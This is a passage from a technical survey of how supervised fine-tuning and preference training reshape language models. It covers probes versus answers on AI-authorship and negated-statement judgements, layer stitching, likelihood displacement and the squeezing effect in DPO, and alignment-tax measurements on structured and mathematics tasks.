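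The last comparison concerned entropy neurons, which can make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. They have large output weights but affect the logits of all tokens almost equally. An active entropy neuron enlarges the residual stream, and the normalisation before the output layer then shrinks all the logits. Du and colleagues picked the ten clearest examples in the last MLP layer of each model. Base and post-trained models shared eight to ten of them, with very similar weights.

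They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain why post-training changes confidence. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared the neurons' weights and not their activations. In the toxicity experiments, DPO changed how active neurons were while hardly changing their weights, and the same could happen here. A later section covers the separate question of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

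### Sensitivity and criterion

Even if a truth direction survives, a model's answers may not follow it. *Represented but misread*, a study by Jochen Laubrock from November 2026, looks for such gaps by comparing probes with answers on questions whose correct answer is known. The main question was whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. For each text, Laubrock computed

score = log P("AI") − log P("human")

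A positive score means that the model favours the answer "AI". Suppose two AI texts score −1 and −2, and two human texts score −3 and −4. The model labels all four human and gets half of them wrong. But both AI texts score higher than both human ones, so moving the dividing line, called the criterion, from 0 to −2.5 would make every answer correct. The model's sensitivity is perfect, but its criterion is badly set. If the AI texts instead scored −3 and −4 and the human texts −1 and −2, the model would again label all four human, but its sensitivity would be negative and no criterion could sort them correctly.

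The measure of sensitivity is d′, introduced above, which depends only on how the scores rank the texts. A common measure of the criterion is

c = −½ ( z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) )

Here the hit rate is the share of AI texts labelled AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts labelled AI. With rates of 16% and 2%, c is about 1.5, which is a strong bias towards answering "human".

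Laubrock checked that sensitivity and the criterion can change separately by telling the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The higher figure shifted the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and never shifted it the other way. In the rest, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both figures. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction.

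The test also showed a change in how models use such information. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal judge in a stable setting would raise every score by ln 16 ≈ 2.77. Base models raised their scores by 0.06 to 0.51 times that amount, while five of the six post-trained models raised theirs by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of the difference arises because post-trained models give more extreme scores in general.

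### Authorship: present in the activations, missing from the answers

Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions, and gave both versions of each model the same plain prompt. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

Probes separated AI from human texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the news and 3.70 for the summaries. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the information was not hard to find. The models' answers mostly scored near zero, and some scored clearly below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the news, which means that properties typical of human writing made it more likely to answer "AI".

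Post-training made this worse on average. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). The average change over three wordings of the prompt was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

A probe trained on news text tended to score human chats as more AI-like than AI-written ones, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, because the marks of AI writing differed between news and chat. This reversal does not justify inferring that models have one internal signal for AI authorship and use it in reverse. Most post-trained models associated long words, nouns and adjectives with AI, although the AI-written chats had fewer long words and adjectives than the human ones. Laubrock suggests that these models may have learned an outdated view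 of AI writing as stiff and formal.

Adding sixteen correctly labelled examples to the prompt reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 tests on the chats. But the post-trained model was still less sensitive than its base model in all five direct comparisons.

Checkpoints from OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 show that the decline on the textbook summaries came from SFT, not DPO. OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT, then stood at −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 at the end. Apertus 1.5's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and stayed within 0.04 of zero through reinforcement learning, DPO and the final stage. Most results for other texts and for Olmo 3 followed the same pattern. One exception was Olmo 3 Instruct, whose d′ on the chats fell only at the preference stage, from −0.09 to −0.30.

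### Layers and positions in the authorship task

Laubrock's experiments combining layers from the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which have 32 layers each, suggest that SFT changed more than the final step from representation to answer. If it had changed only that step, each hybrid should have behaved like the checkpoint that supplied its upper layers. But when the first 8 layers of Apertus came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d′ on the summaries was 0.59, slightly above the base model's own score. The reverse hybrid scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, taking the first 16 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model restored the base level, and taking the first 6 from the SFT model and the rest from the base model produced the whole decline.

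The early layers are therefore enough to produce the change, but the model may make the wrong judgement elsewhere. Some hybrids also behaved unlike either of the models they were built from. With a single SFT layer below 31 base layers, Apertus reached 0.73, well above both. Similar hybrids judged factual statements normally, which suggests that stitching does no general damage, though judgements close to chance may be easier to disturb. On the chats, using base layers early in the model removed most or all of the effect of SFT, but using only the first eight SFT layers did not produce it.

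To find which part of the prompt carried the difference between the base and SFT models, Laubrock swapped their activations either at the tokens of the text or at the tokens after it, which contain the question and the answer cue. At layer 16, swapping activations at the text tokens had almost no effect, while swapping them at the later tokens transferred the whole difference. In Apertus, the base model's activations at the later tokens raised the SFT model from −0.04 to 0.41, and the SFT model's activations lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

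By layer 16, though, the later tokens have already taken up information from the text, so changing the text's activations there may be too late to have an effect. A sweep over 12 layers tested this possibility. In OLMo 2, the text's activations had no effect at any layer, and the tokens after the text carried the difference from layer 12 onward. In Apertus, the SFT model's text activations moved the base model 22% to 46% of the way at layers 2 to 12, and had no effect from layer 14. In the lower layers of both models, the instruction before the text, which already names the two possible answers, also carried part of the difference.

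The probe transfer results fit this account. On the chats, the only texts hard enough to make the test informative, a probe moved between the base and final checkpoints lost at most 0.16 in d′ at the tokens of the text. At the last token, where the answer forms, the average loss in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9 across the three sets of texts. For authorship, post-training mostly left the representation of the text intact, as the hypothesis predicts. But the change began in early layers and made the judgement itself worse, so it was not limited to the output or its format.

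### Negated statements: an answer that SFT repaired

Laubrock repeated the analysis with 748 pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes reached the highest measurable d′, 4.54, in every base model. The models' own answers were much less consistent.

| | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
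| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" almost every time. Their scores still differed somewhat between true and false statements, but Apertus tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true. SFT fixed these problems in both models, and the later stages mostly kept the improvement. The Gemma results are less certain, because those base models put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False".

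Post-training had much less effect on affirmative statements about miscellaneous facts. The OLMo 2 base model's answers already scored 1.79 on these, close to its probe's 2.15, so they left little information unused. Training helped most where the model's answers fell short of what it represented, and helped little where the model lacked the fact.

A probe trained on affirmative statements and applied to the negated ones scored −1.28 in the base version of OLMo 2 and −1.43 in that of Apertus. The base models may therefore have been responding only to whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same procedure gave 0.69 and 3.05. These results qualify Du and colleagues' conclusion that post-training preserves the truth direction. The direction may survive for simple statements while SFT changes how it applies to negated ones.

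Stitching located the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16. In Apertus, a model with its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model still judged almost perfectly. d′ fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94 with 16. Patching the SFT model's activations into the base model then showed where in the prompt the repair appeared. The table gives the share of the repair that the OLMo 2 base model gained from patching at each position.

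| Layer | Tokens of the statement | Tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The repair appears first in the statement and then moves to the tokens that follow it. By layer 20 the statement contributes nothing, and the last token accounts for 89% of the repair. At layer 12, a better representation of the statement was therefore enough for the base model's own upper layers to produce a mostly correct answer. The same happened when the statement came before the question, so OLMo 2 had learned to represent a negated statement differently even before reading the question.

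This is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis in these experiments, but it doesn't hold equally for other models. The statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the repair in Apertus, 19% in Gemma 3 4B and 45% in Gemma 3 12B. In Apertus, the tokens after the statement already carried 96% of the repair at layer 10. SFT can evidently fix the same error by changing either how a model represents the statement or how later tokens use it.

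### Two thousand labelled examples

SFT improved the models' judgements of truth but damaged their judgements of authorship, possibly because the models learned to interpret only the kinds of questions they were trained on. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A sample of the Apertus data showed a similar pattern.

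The controlled OLMo 2 training experiment mentioned earlier tested this idea. Four of its five conditions added about 2,000 judgements of German news articles to the shared conversations, and these judgements differed only in their labels or in the question. One set had correct authorship labels, one had labels that marked the more formal articles as AI-written, one had random labels, and the fourth had questions about the article's topic instead of its authorship. The table gives d′ for the authorship answers, averaged over three runs.

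| Added examples | New articles from the same source | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formality labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the model good at recognizing AI authorship in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, including texts from AI models that had not contributed to the training examples. The same training made it worse than chance on the chats, where the signs of AI authorship found in news articles were misleading.

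Laubrock tested this explanation by scoring each chat message with a probe for AI-written news, fitted on the base model before fine-tuning. These scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but only at 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Scores from a word-frequency classifier trained on the same news correlated with the correct-label models' answers at only 0.32. Fine-tuning apparently linked the answer to something the base model already represented, and the link remained even where that information no longer helped.

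Probes at the tokens of the texts transferred almost perfectly to the fine-tuned models. At the last token, however, the loss in the upper layers reached 2.09 on the newspaper segments with correct labels. With random labels it still reached 0.86, although those labels barely changed the answers on these segments. A large internal change at the last token therefore does not guarantee a large change in behaviour.

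The experiment shows that a small amount of SFT data can set the direction of a judgement. It doesn't explain the original decline, because the version without added judgements did not reproduce it. OLMo 2's official SFT used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights, while these runs used about 2% of that data and trained small added matrices. Testing whether DPO can redirect a judgement as easily would require a comparable experiment with preference pairs.

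### Recognising one's own writing

Post-training can also create an ability close to the one it damaged here. An earlier study, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), found that post-training gave the model the ability to recognise its own texts. Steering the model along a direction in the residual stream could also change whether it claimed to have written a text.

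The two findings are compatible, since recognising one's own style is different from distinguishing AI text from human text in general. A base model imitates many kinds of human writing, so it may have no distinctive style to recognise. Post-training gives it one, which would help it identify its own answers but not necessarily another model's imitation of a student's chat message.

Even when a model judges its own writing, its yes-or-no answers can understate its ability to tell AI text from human text. In a pilot test with the German chats, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Claude's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so its main problem was too strict a threshold for calling a message AI-written. GPT-5.4's ratings separated the messages less well, with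 an AUC of 0.53 to 0.73.

### Political orientation in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, applies the idea of an intact representation behind changed answers to party politics. Tam had earlier trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, using activations from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.935. The new study gave the base and Instruct models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured how far each activation pointed along the probe's direction:

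partisan score = h · w

Higher scores are more Republican. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), and the Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07). The models' answers differed accordingly. The base model continued the sentence about abortion by calling access a right, and wrote about the Heritage Foundation as if speaking for it, while the Instruct model described the subject and listed several points of view.

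Tam then used a sparse autoencoder to find five features related to political positions, such as attacks on President Biden and progressive advocacy. On these prompts, these features were occasionally active in the base model and never in the Instruct model. Adding the anti-Biden feature to the base model's activations made it call federal diversity programmes a joke, while the Instruct model kept to a neutral description. Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan representations in place but cut their connection to the text the model produces.

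The probe's success on tweets is solid evidence that the Instruct model still represents partisanship. The evidence for compression is weaker because the probe's direction comes from the Instruct model alone. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. Settling this would require a probe trained on the base model. The scores also partly reflect style. The feature that contributed most to the Instruct model's scores responded to numbered points and formal citations, which were more common in Republican tweets. An assistant that answers nearly everything in the same format could therefore have a narrow range of scores for reasons unrelated to politics. The Instruct model also used 65% fewer distinct features across the prompts, so comparing the spread along other directions would help show whether the compression is specific to partisanship.

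Training has not completely stopped the partisan direction from affecting the Instruct model's answers. In Tam's earlier work, steering the model along the whole direction reversed its political stance in some answers. At the same steering strength, the anti-Biden feature moves the partisan score only about an eighth as far, so the Instruct model may need stronger steering than the base model does.

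The study also attributes every difference between the two models to RLHF, but the model could have learned the same neutrality during SFT, from example answers with balanced lists of arguments. As in the Gemma 2 study, comparing two endpoints can show that a structure survives training or that the finished model behaves differently, but not which stage caused the change. The Tulu 3 checkpoints start from the same Llama base model that Tam used, so training a separate partisan probe on each could show whether the scores narrow during SFT or DPO.

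## How DPO can lower the probability of a correct answer

DPO added little to the damage that SFT did to authorship judgements, but it can make the chosen answer in a training pair less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops more.

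### How the loss can improve while both answers decline

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −10 and the rejected answer −11. At the start of training the preference margin is zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the chosen answer is at −12 and the rejected one at −18:

margin = 0.1 × ( (−12 + 10) − (−18 + 11) ) = 0.1 × (−2 + 7) = 0.5

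loss = −log σ(0.5) = 0.474

The loss has fallen by almost a third, yet the chosen answer is now e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely than before. Training won't stop there, because DPO scales each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(margin), which has only dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. With β at 0.1, the rejected answer's log-probability must fall about 29 more than the chosen one's before that factor shrinks to a tenth of its starting value.

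The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss places no restriction on which. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, illustrate this with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the training data consist of one judgement that a is better than b. The DPO loss is then

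loss = log( 1 + ( π(b) / π(a) )^β )

The DPO loss reaches its minimum when π(b) is zero and π(a) is anything above zero. A model that always answers a reaches this minimum, but so does a model that answers a half the time and c, the worst answer, the other half.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls although the training loss has improved. They consider it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Displacement does the most harm where few answers are correct, so they classify the drops in mathematics performance that others have reported after DPO, covered in the next section, as catastrophic.

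Researchers had attributed this drop to large datasets, models too small to fit them, or the SFT before DPO. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking for a one-token answer that agreed or disagreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
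|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

Displacement occurred with a single training example, in a model with 8 billion parameters, and in base models without SFT. When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly moved to harmless variants of the chosen token. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning to both.

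The cause lies in how the model computes logits from its final hidden state h and the tokens' output embeddings e. A DPO step adjusts the embeddings of the two tokens, which helps the chosen one, and it also moves h along e_c − e_r, the direction that Raina and colleagues treat as a steering vector. That second change alters the logit of every token z in proportion to

e_z · ( e_c − e_r )

Suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 1). If "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, e_c − e_r is (1, 0). Moving h by one unit in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows, which lowers the loss, but only the logit of "Yes" rises. Subtracting the embedding of one negative word from that of another removes most of the negative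 meaning they share, and what is left can point towards "Yes". "No" loses probability if the effect of moving h outweighs the direct adjustment to the embedding of "No".

For longer answers, the hidden states matter as well as the embeddings. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The derivation assumes that training can change each hidden state freely, which isn't true of a real network, so Razin and colleagues tested the score empirically. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. For every model,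 the higher a set's scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen answers fell. Training on the lowest-scoring set made its chosen answers more likely.

The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. The similarity that matters is therefore between the model's representations of the two answers, so the same pair could be harmless for one model and harmful for another. Length also affects the score, because nearly all hidden states have positive dot products with each other. Pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score high because of length alone, so Razin and colleagues normalised the score for length when they filtered data.

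In an experiment on refusal, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the refusal was preferred in every pair with one refusal and one compliant answer. Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. When trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores, the models refused more often than before training.

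This is a severe failure in a plausible setting, but Razin and colleagues don't claim it is typical. DPO often improves how well models follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from the rejected answer instead. Consider a single token position where the possible tokens have probabilities π_i. A training step of size η that lowers the log-probability of the rejected token r changes the logits z by

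Δz_r = −η ( 1 − π_r )

Δz_i = η π_i for every other token i

The other logits all rise, but the most likely token's logit rises most. Because the probabilities must add up to one, tokens whose logits rose only a little can end up less likely than before. The table shows this for four tokens with η = 1. The last column adds an equally strong upward push on the chosen token.

| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering D and raising B |
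|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| B (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| D (rejected) | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Lowering D frees less than 0.02 of probability, yet A gains 0.11, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the probability of the rejected token falls and that of the most likely other token rises. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability. These losses are largest when the model already concentrates its probability on one token and when the rejected token was already unlikely, since lowering it then frees almost no probability.

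Fixed preference datasets often meet the second condition because people or other models wrote the answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. Their loss is small, but DPO often still lowers their probability too strongly.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked how likely the models were to give many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. They also added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the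 data. The probability had moved to the tokens the model already favoured at each step, which don't necessarily form a good answer and may lead to repeated phrases.

The squeezing effect alone can't explain why chosen answers become less likely. In the last column of the table, B rises from 0.20 to 0.41 because the push on the chosen token cancels the squeezing. Razin and colleagues prove that with one-token answers and a fixed hidden state, the chosen answer never becomes less likely. Displacement in their one-token experiments therefore requires the hidden state to change. In longer answers, the chosen and rejected tokens follow different preceding texts, so the two pushes need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland say the squeezing effect is more complicated in that case.

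The two accounts also seem to imply different choices of training data. Ren and Sutherland favour rejected answers that the model wrote, since it gives these a high probability. But in the refusal experiment the model wrote both answers, and displacement was severe because the two were so similar. Together, the results suggest using rejected answers that the model might well write but represents quite differently from the chosen ones.

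Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse than one given ordinary SFT, and its answers won 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, its answers won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The problem may not be limited to DPO, since GRPO also lowers the probability of answers that score below average. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before each update.

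### Adding a likelihood term

A more common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y_c|x)

In the example at the start of this section, the DPO loss fell by 0.219 while the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2. The added term raises the loss by 2λ, so the total loss increases if λ is above about 0.11. In Liu and colleagues' three-answer example, the only solution with the added term is to always give answer a.

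Liu and colleagues point out that raising β can't replace the added log-probability term for the chosen answer, because β changes only the size of the gradient from each pair, whereas the term also changes its direction. Razin and colleagues show that the term adds λ‖∇ log π(y_c|x)‖² to the rate at which the chosen answer's log-probability changes. This amount can't be negative, but if λ is small, it may not be enough to keep the log-probability from falling.

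In the refusal experiment, the term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering out similar pairs raised it further. The term also protects only the chosen answers in the training data, so a correct answer to another kind of question may still lose probability.

### Three structured tasks

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tested how training with the likelihood term affects performance on other tasks. An alignment tax is a loss of ability caused by training a model to behave as wanted. Yuan started from an SFT version of Qwen3.5-4B and trained small added matrices in 8 of its 32 layers, using DPO with β = 0.5, log-probabilities averaged per token, and a likelihood term with λ = 0.5.

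Yuan used 647 preference pairs about company filings, 549 of them for training. In 447 pairs, the chosen answer was an analysis of about 200 words and the rejected answer was a shortened version without numbers, dates or section references. In the other 200 pairs, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. The extraction task required a company's ticker symbol and the section and date of a filing. The JSON task required a tool call in a fixed data format, and the routing task required one of five short labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

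An ordinary significance test may find no difference because it has too little data. Yuan therefore used equivalence tests, which count an ability as preserved only if the plausible range of change lies entirely within limits set in advance, here 5 points either way. The 90% confidence interval had to lie within these limits both when calculated across training runs and when calculated across questions, and at least seven of the eight runs had to stay within them individually. Yuan fixed these rules after pilot work on two of the random seeds and before running the other six.

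| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | Equivalent |
| JSON calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | Not equivalent |

JSON calls narrowly failed the test because the interval across questions reached −5.31. Most of the errors were wrong ticker symbols in otherwise valid calls. Routing got worse in every run, by 17 to 45 points. Some routing errors were invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These peaked at 19.6% of answers partway through training and fell to 10.6% by the end. Wrong choices among the five valid labels kept rising on average, and reached 25.8%.

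By the end of training, the probability of the chosen answers in the training data had hardly changed. Over 96% of the preference margin came from suppressing the rejected answers, whose probability per token fell by a factor of about a million. Yuan trained and tested the model with weights compressed to 4 bits. With the same added matrices on the uncompressed model, the factor was only about 375. A large margin is therefore a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost.

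On the uncompressed model, the average log-probability per token of correct answers to the test questions fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for JSON calls and 1.47 for routing. Accuracy losses followed the same order but weren't proportional. Log-probability fell only 1.4 times as far for routing as for JSON calls, while accuracy fell more than eight times as far. A model can still answer correctly after the correct answer loses probability, as long as no other answer becomes more likely than it. For extraction, Yuan compared correct answers with versions that named the wrong section or company. The wrong versions lost more probability in all eight runs, so the correct answers' lead grew.

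### A change of format scored as a collapse

Partway through training, when the margin was about 3, extraction accuracy also averaged only 0.616 under strict string matching. It rose to 0.988 on the same outputs when Yuan counted "1" and "Item 1" as the same section. In the first run, all 69 answers that changed from wrong to right under the new scoring differed from the expected text only in how they wrote the section.

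The change of format was mostly temporary, with such answers falling from 37% of the total at that point to 9% at the end. Yuan noticed the problem in the pilot and settled on the looser rule before the main runs, so the rule was not an attempt to rescue a disappointing result. Formatting can't explain the routing loss in the same way, because that scorer ignored capitalisation and accepted extra text after a valid label. An invented label would be useless to a program that expects one of five labels.

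### What the missing control leaves undecided

Yuan did not run the same training without the likelihood term. The likelihood of the chosen answers stayed stable, as it should with the term, but it might have stayed stable anyway because the two answers in most pairs differed in obvious ways. Yuan therefore doesn't show that the term worked, or whether ordinary DPO would have damaged routing more or less.

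The term could even have caused some of the damage. In more than two thirds of the training pairs, the chosen answer was long and analytical, and the term trained the model to imitate those answers at every step. That could plausibly make a model worse at replying with a single label, whatever happened to the rejected answers. The 96% figure doesn't rule this out, because it measures where the margin came from, not which updates harmed routing.

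Yuan suggests that performance drops more on tasks whose format is further from the long answers in the training data. With three tasks, it is hard to tell whether the differences come from format or from familiarity with the content. At least 81 of the 160 extraction questions concerned a company and section that also appeared in the preference data, while routing had no such overlap.

Setting λ to zero would show the effect of the preference loss alone. Training with only the likelihood term would show how much of the routing loss comes from imitating long answers, which is an effect of SFT even when it happens during preference training.

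## Arithmetic, mathematics and logic after preference training

The idea of an alignment tax became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but RLHF had lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. These covered translation from French, sentence completion (HellaSwag) and reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP). DROP is the closest to mathematics because many of its questions require counting or arithmetic with numbers from a passage.

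Ouyang and colleagues reduced the losses by adding pretraining text to the RLHF objective:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · average log π(pretraining text)

The last term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. It improved scores on all affected benchmarks, although those on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below GPT-3's. Raising β worked less well, probably because the KL penalty applies only to the answers the model writes during RLHF and does little to protect its behaviour on other text.

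A later remedy is to average the weights of the models before and after RLHF. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which this gave the best trade-off of the methods tested. Averaging was unreliable in the 2025 paper's own experiments, and one merged model often repeated words without reaching an answer. Those experiments merged coding and reasoning models with earlier checkpoints, so the failure may not apply to RLHF.

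### When DPO raises or lowers mathematics scores

When Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO in 2024, they compared it with other preference algorithms on a range of benchmarks, and scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, varied the most. Almost every algorithm lowered GSM8K scores in at least one setting. ORPO was the main exception, and Meng and colleagues attributed this to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term in its loss.

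Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Full-Step-DPO* how much the result can depend on the starting model. They took four models already trained with SFT on mathematics and compared ordinary DPO with two variants that work on individual steps of a solution. Each cell gives the MATH score, then the GSM8K score.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
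| Llama 3 8B SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2 7B SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

DPO changed GSM8K scores by between +0.9 and −61.0 points. The DeepSeekMath and Qwen2 models started two points apart on both GSM8K and MATH, so initial ability can't explain why DeepSeekMath improved slightly while Qwen2 got much worse. (The paper gives Qwen2's loss on MATH as 23.9 points, but the scores it reports imply 33.9, so one of the figures is wrong.) A loss as large as Qwen2's looks more like the model failing to write out solutions properly than forgetting arithmetic, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

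DPO can harm a model's mathematical ability partly because it treats a whole solution as good or bad. If a rejected solution goes wrong only at its fourth step, DPO still lowers the probability of the entire solution, including the three correct steps before the error. DPO could also make the chosen solution less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

Step-DPO avoids penalising the correct steps by comparing only the first wrong step with a correct alternative. Full-Step-DPO keeps every step but gives each a weight. A second model, the process reward model, estimates how likely step i is to be correct, as a score r_i between 0 and 1. The weights are

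α_i = exp(γ r_i) / Σ_j exp(γ r_j) for a chosen solution

α_i = exp(−γ r_i) / Σ_j exp(−γ r_j) for a rejected solution

Steps that look correct therefore get more weight in chosen solutions, and steps that look wrong get more weight in rejected ones. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5. At that setting, if a rejected solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their weights are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42.

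These weights are close to an equal split of 0.33 each. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, no step in a solution can have more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the weight of another. It seems unlikely that such a mild adjustment alone turned Qwen2's 61-point drop on GSM8K into a one-point gain.

The methods also differ in a way that may matter more, because the new method's step weights always add up to one for each solution, whereas ordinary DPO gives each step a weight of one. Xu and colleagues say that their method becomes ordinary DPO as γ approaches zero, but by their formula each solution's gradient would still be divided by its number of steps, which limits the influence of long solutions. They found that accuracy fell when γ was too low or too high, so the step scores probably help, but a run with γ at zero on the Qwen2 model would show how much of the benefit comes from the division.

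### Which wrong solutions to reject

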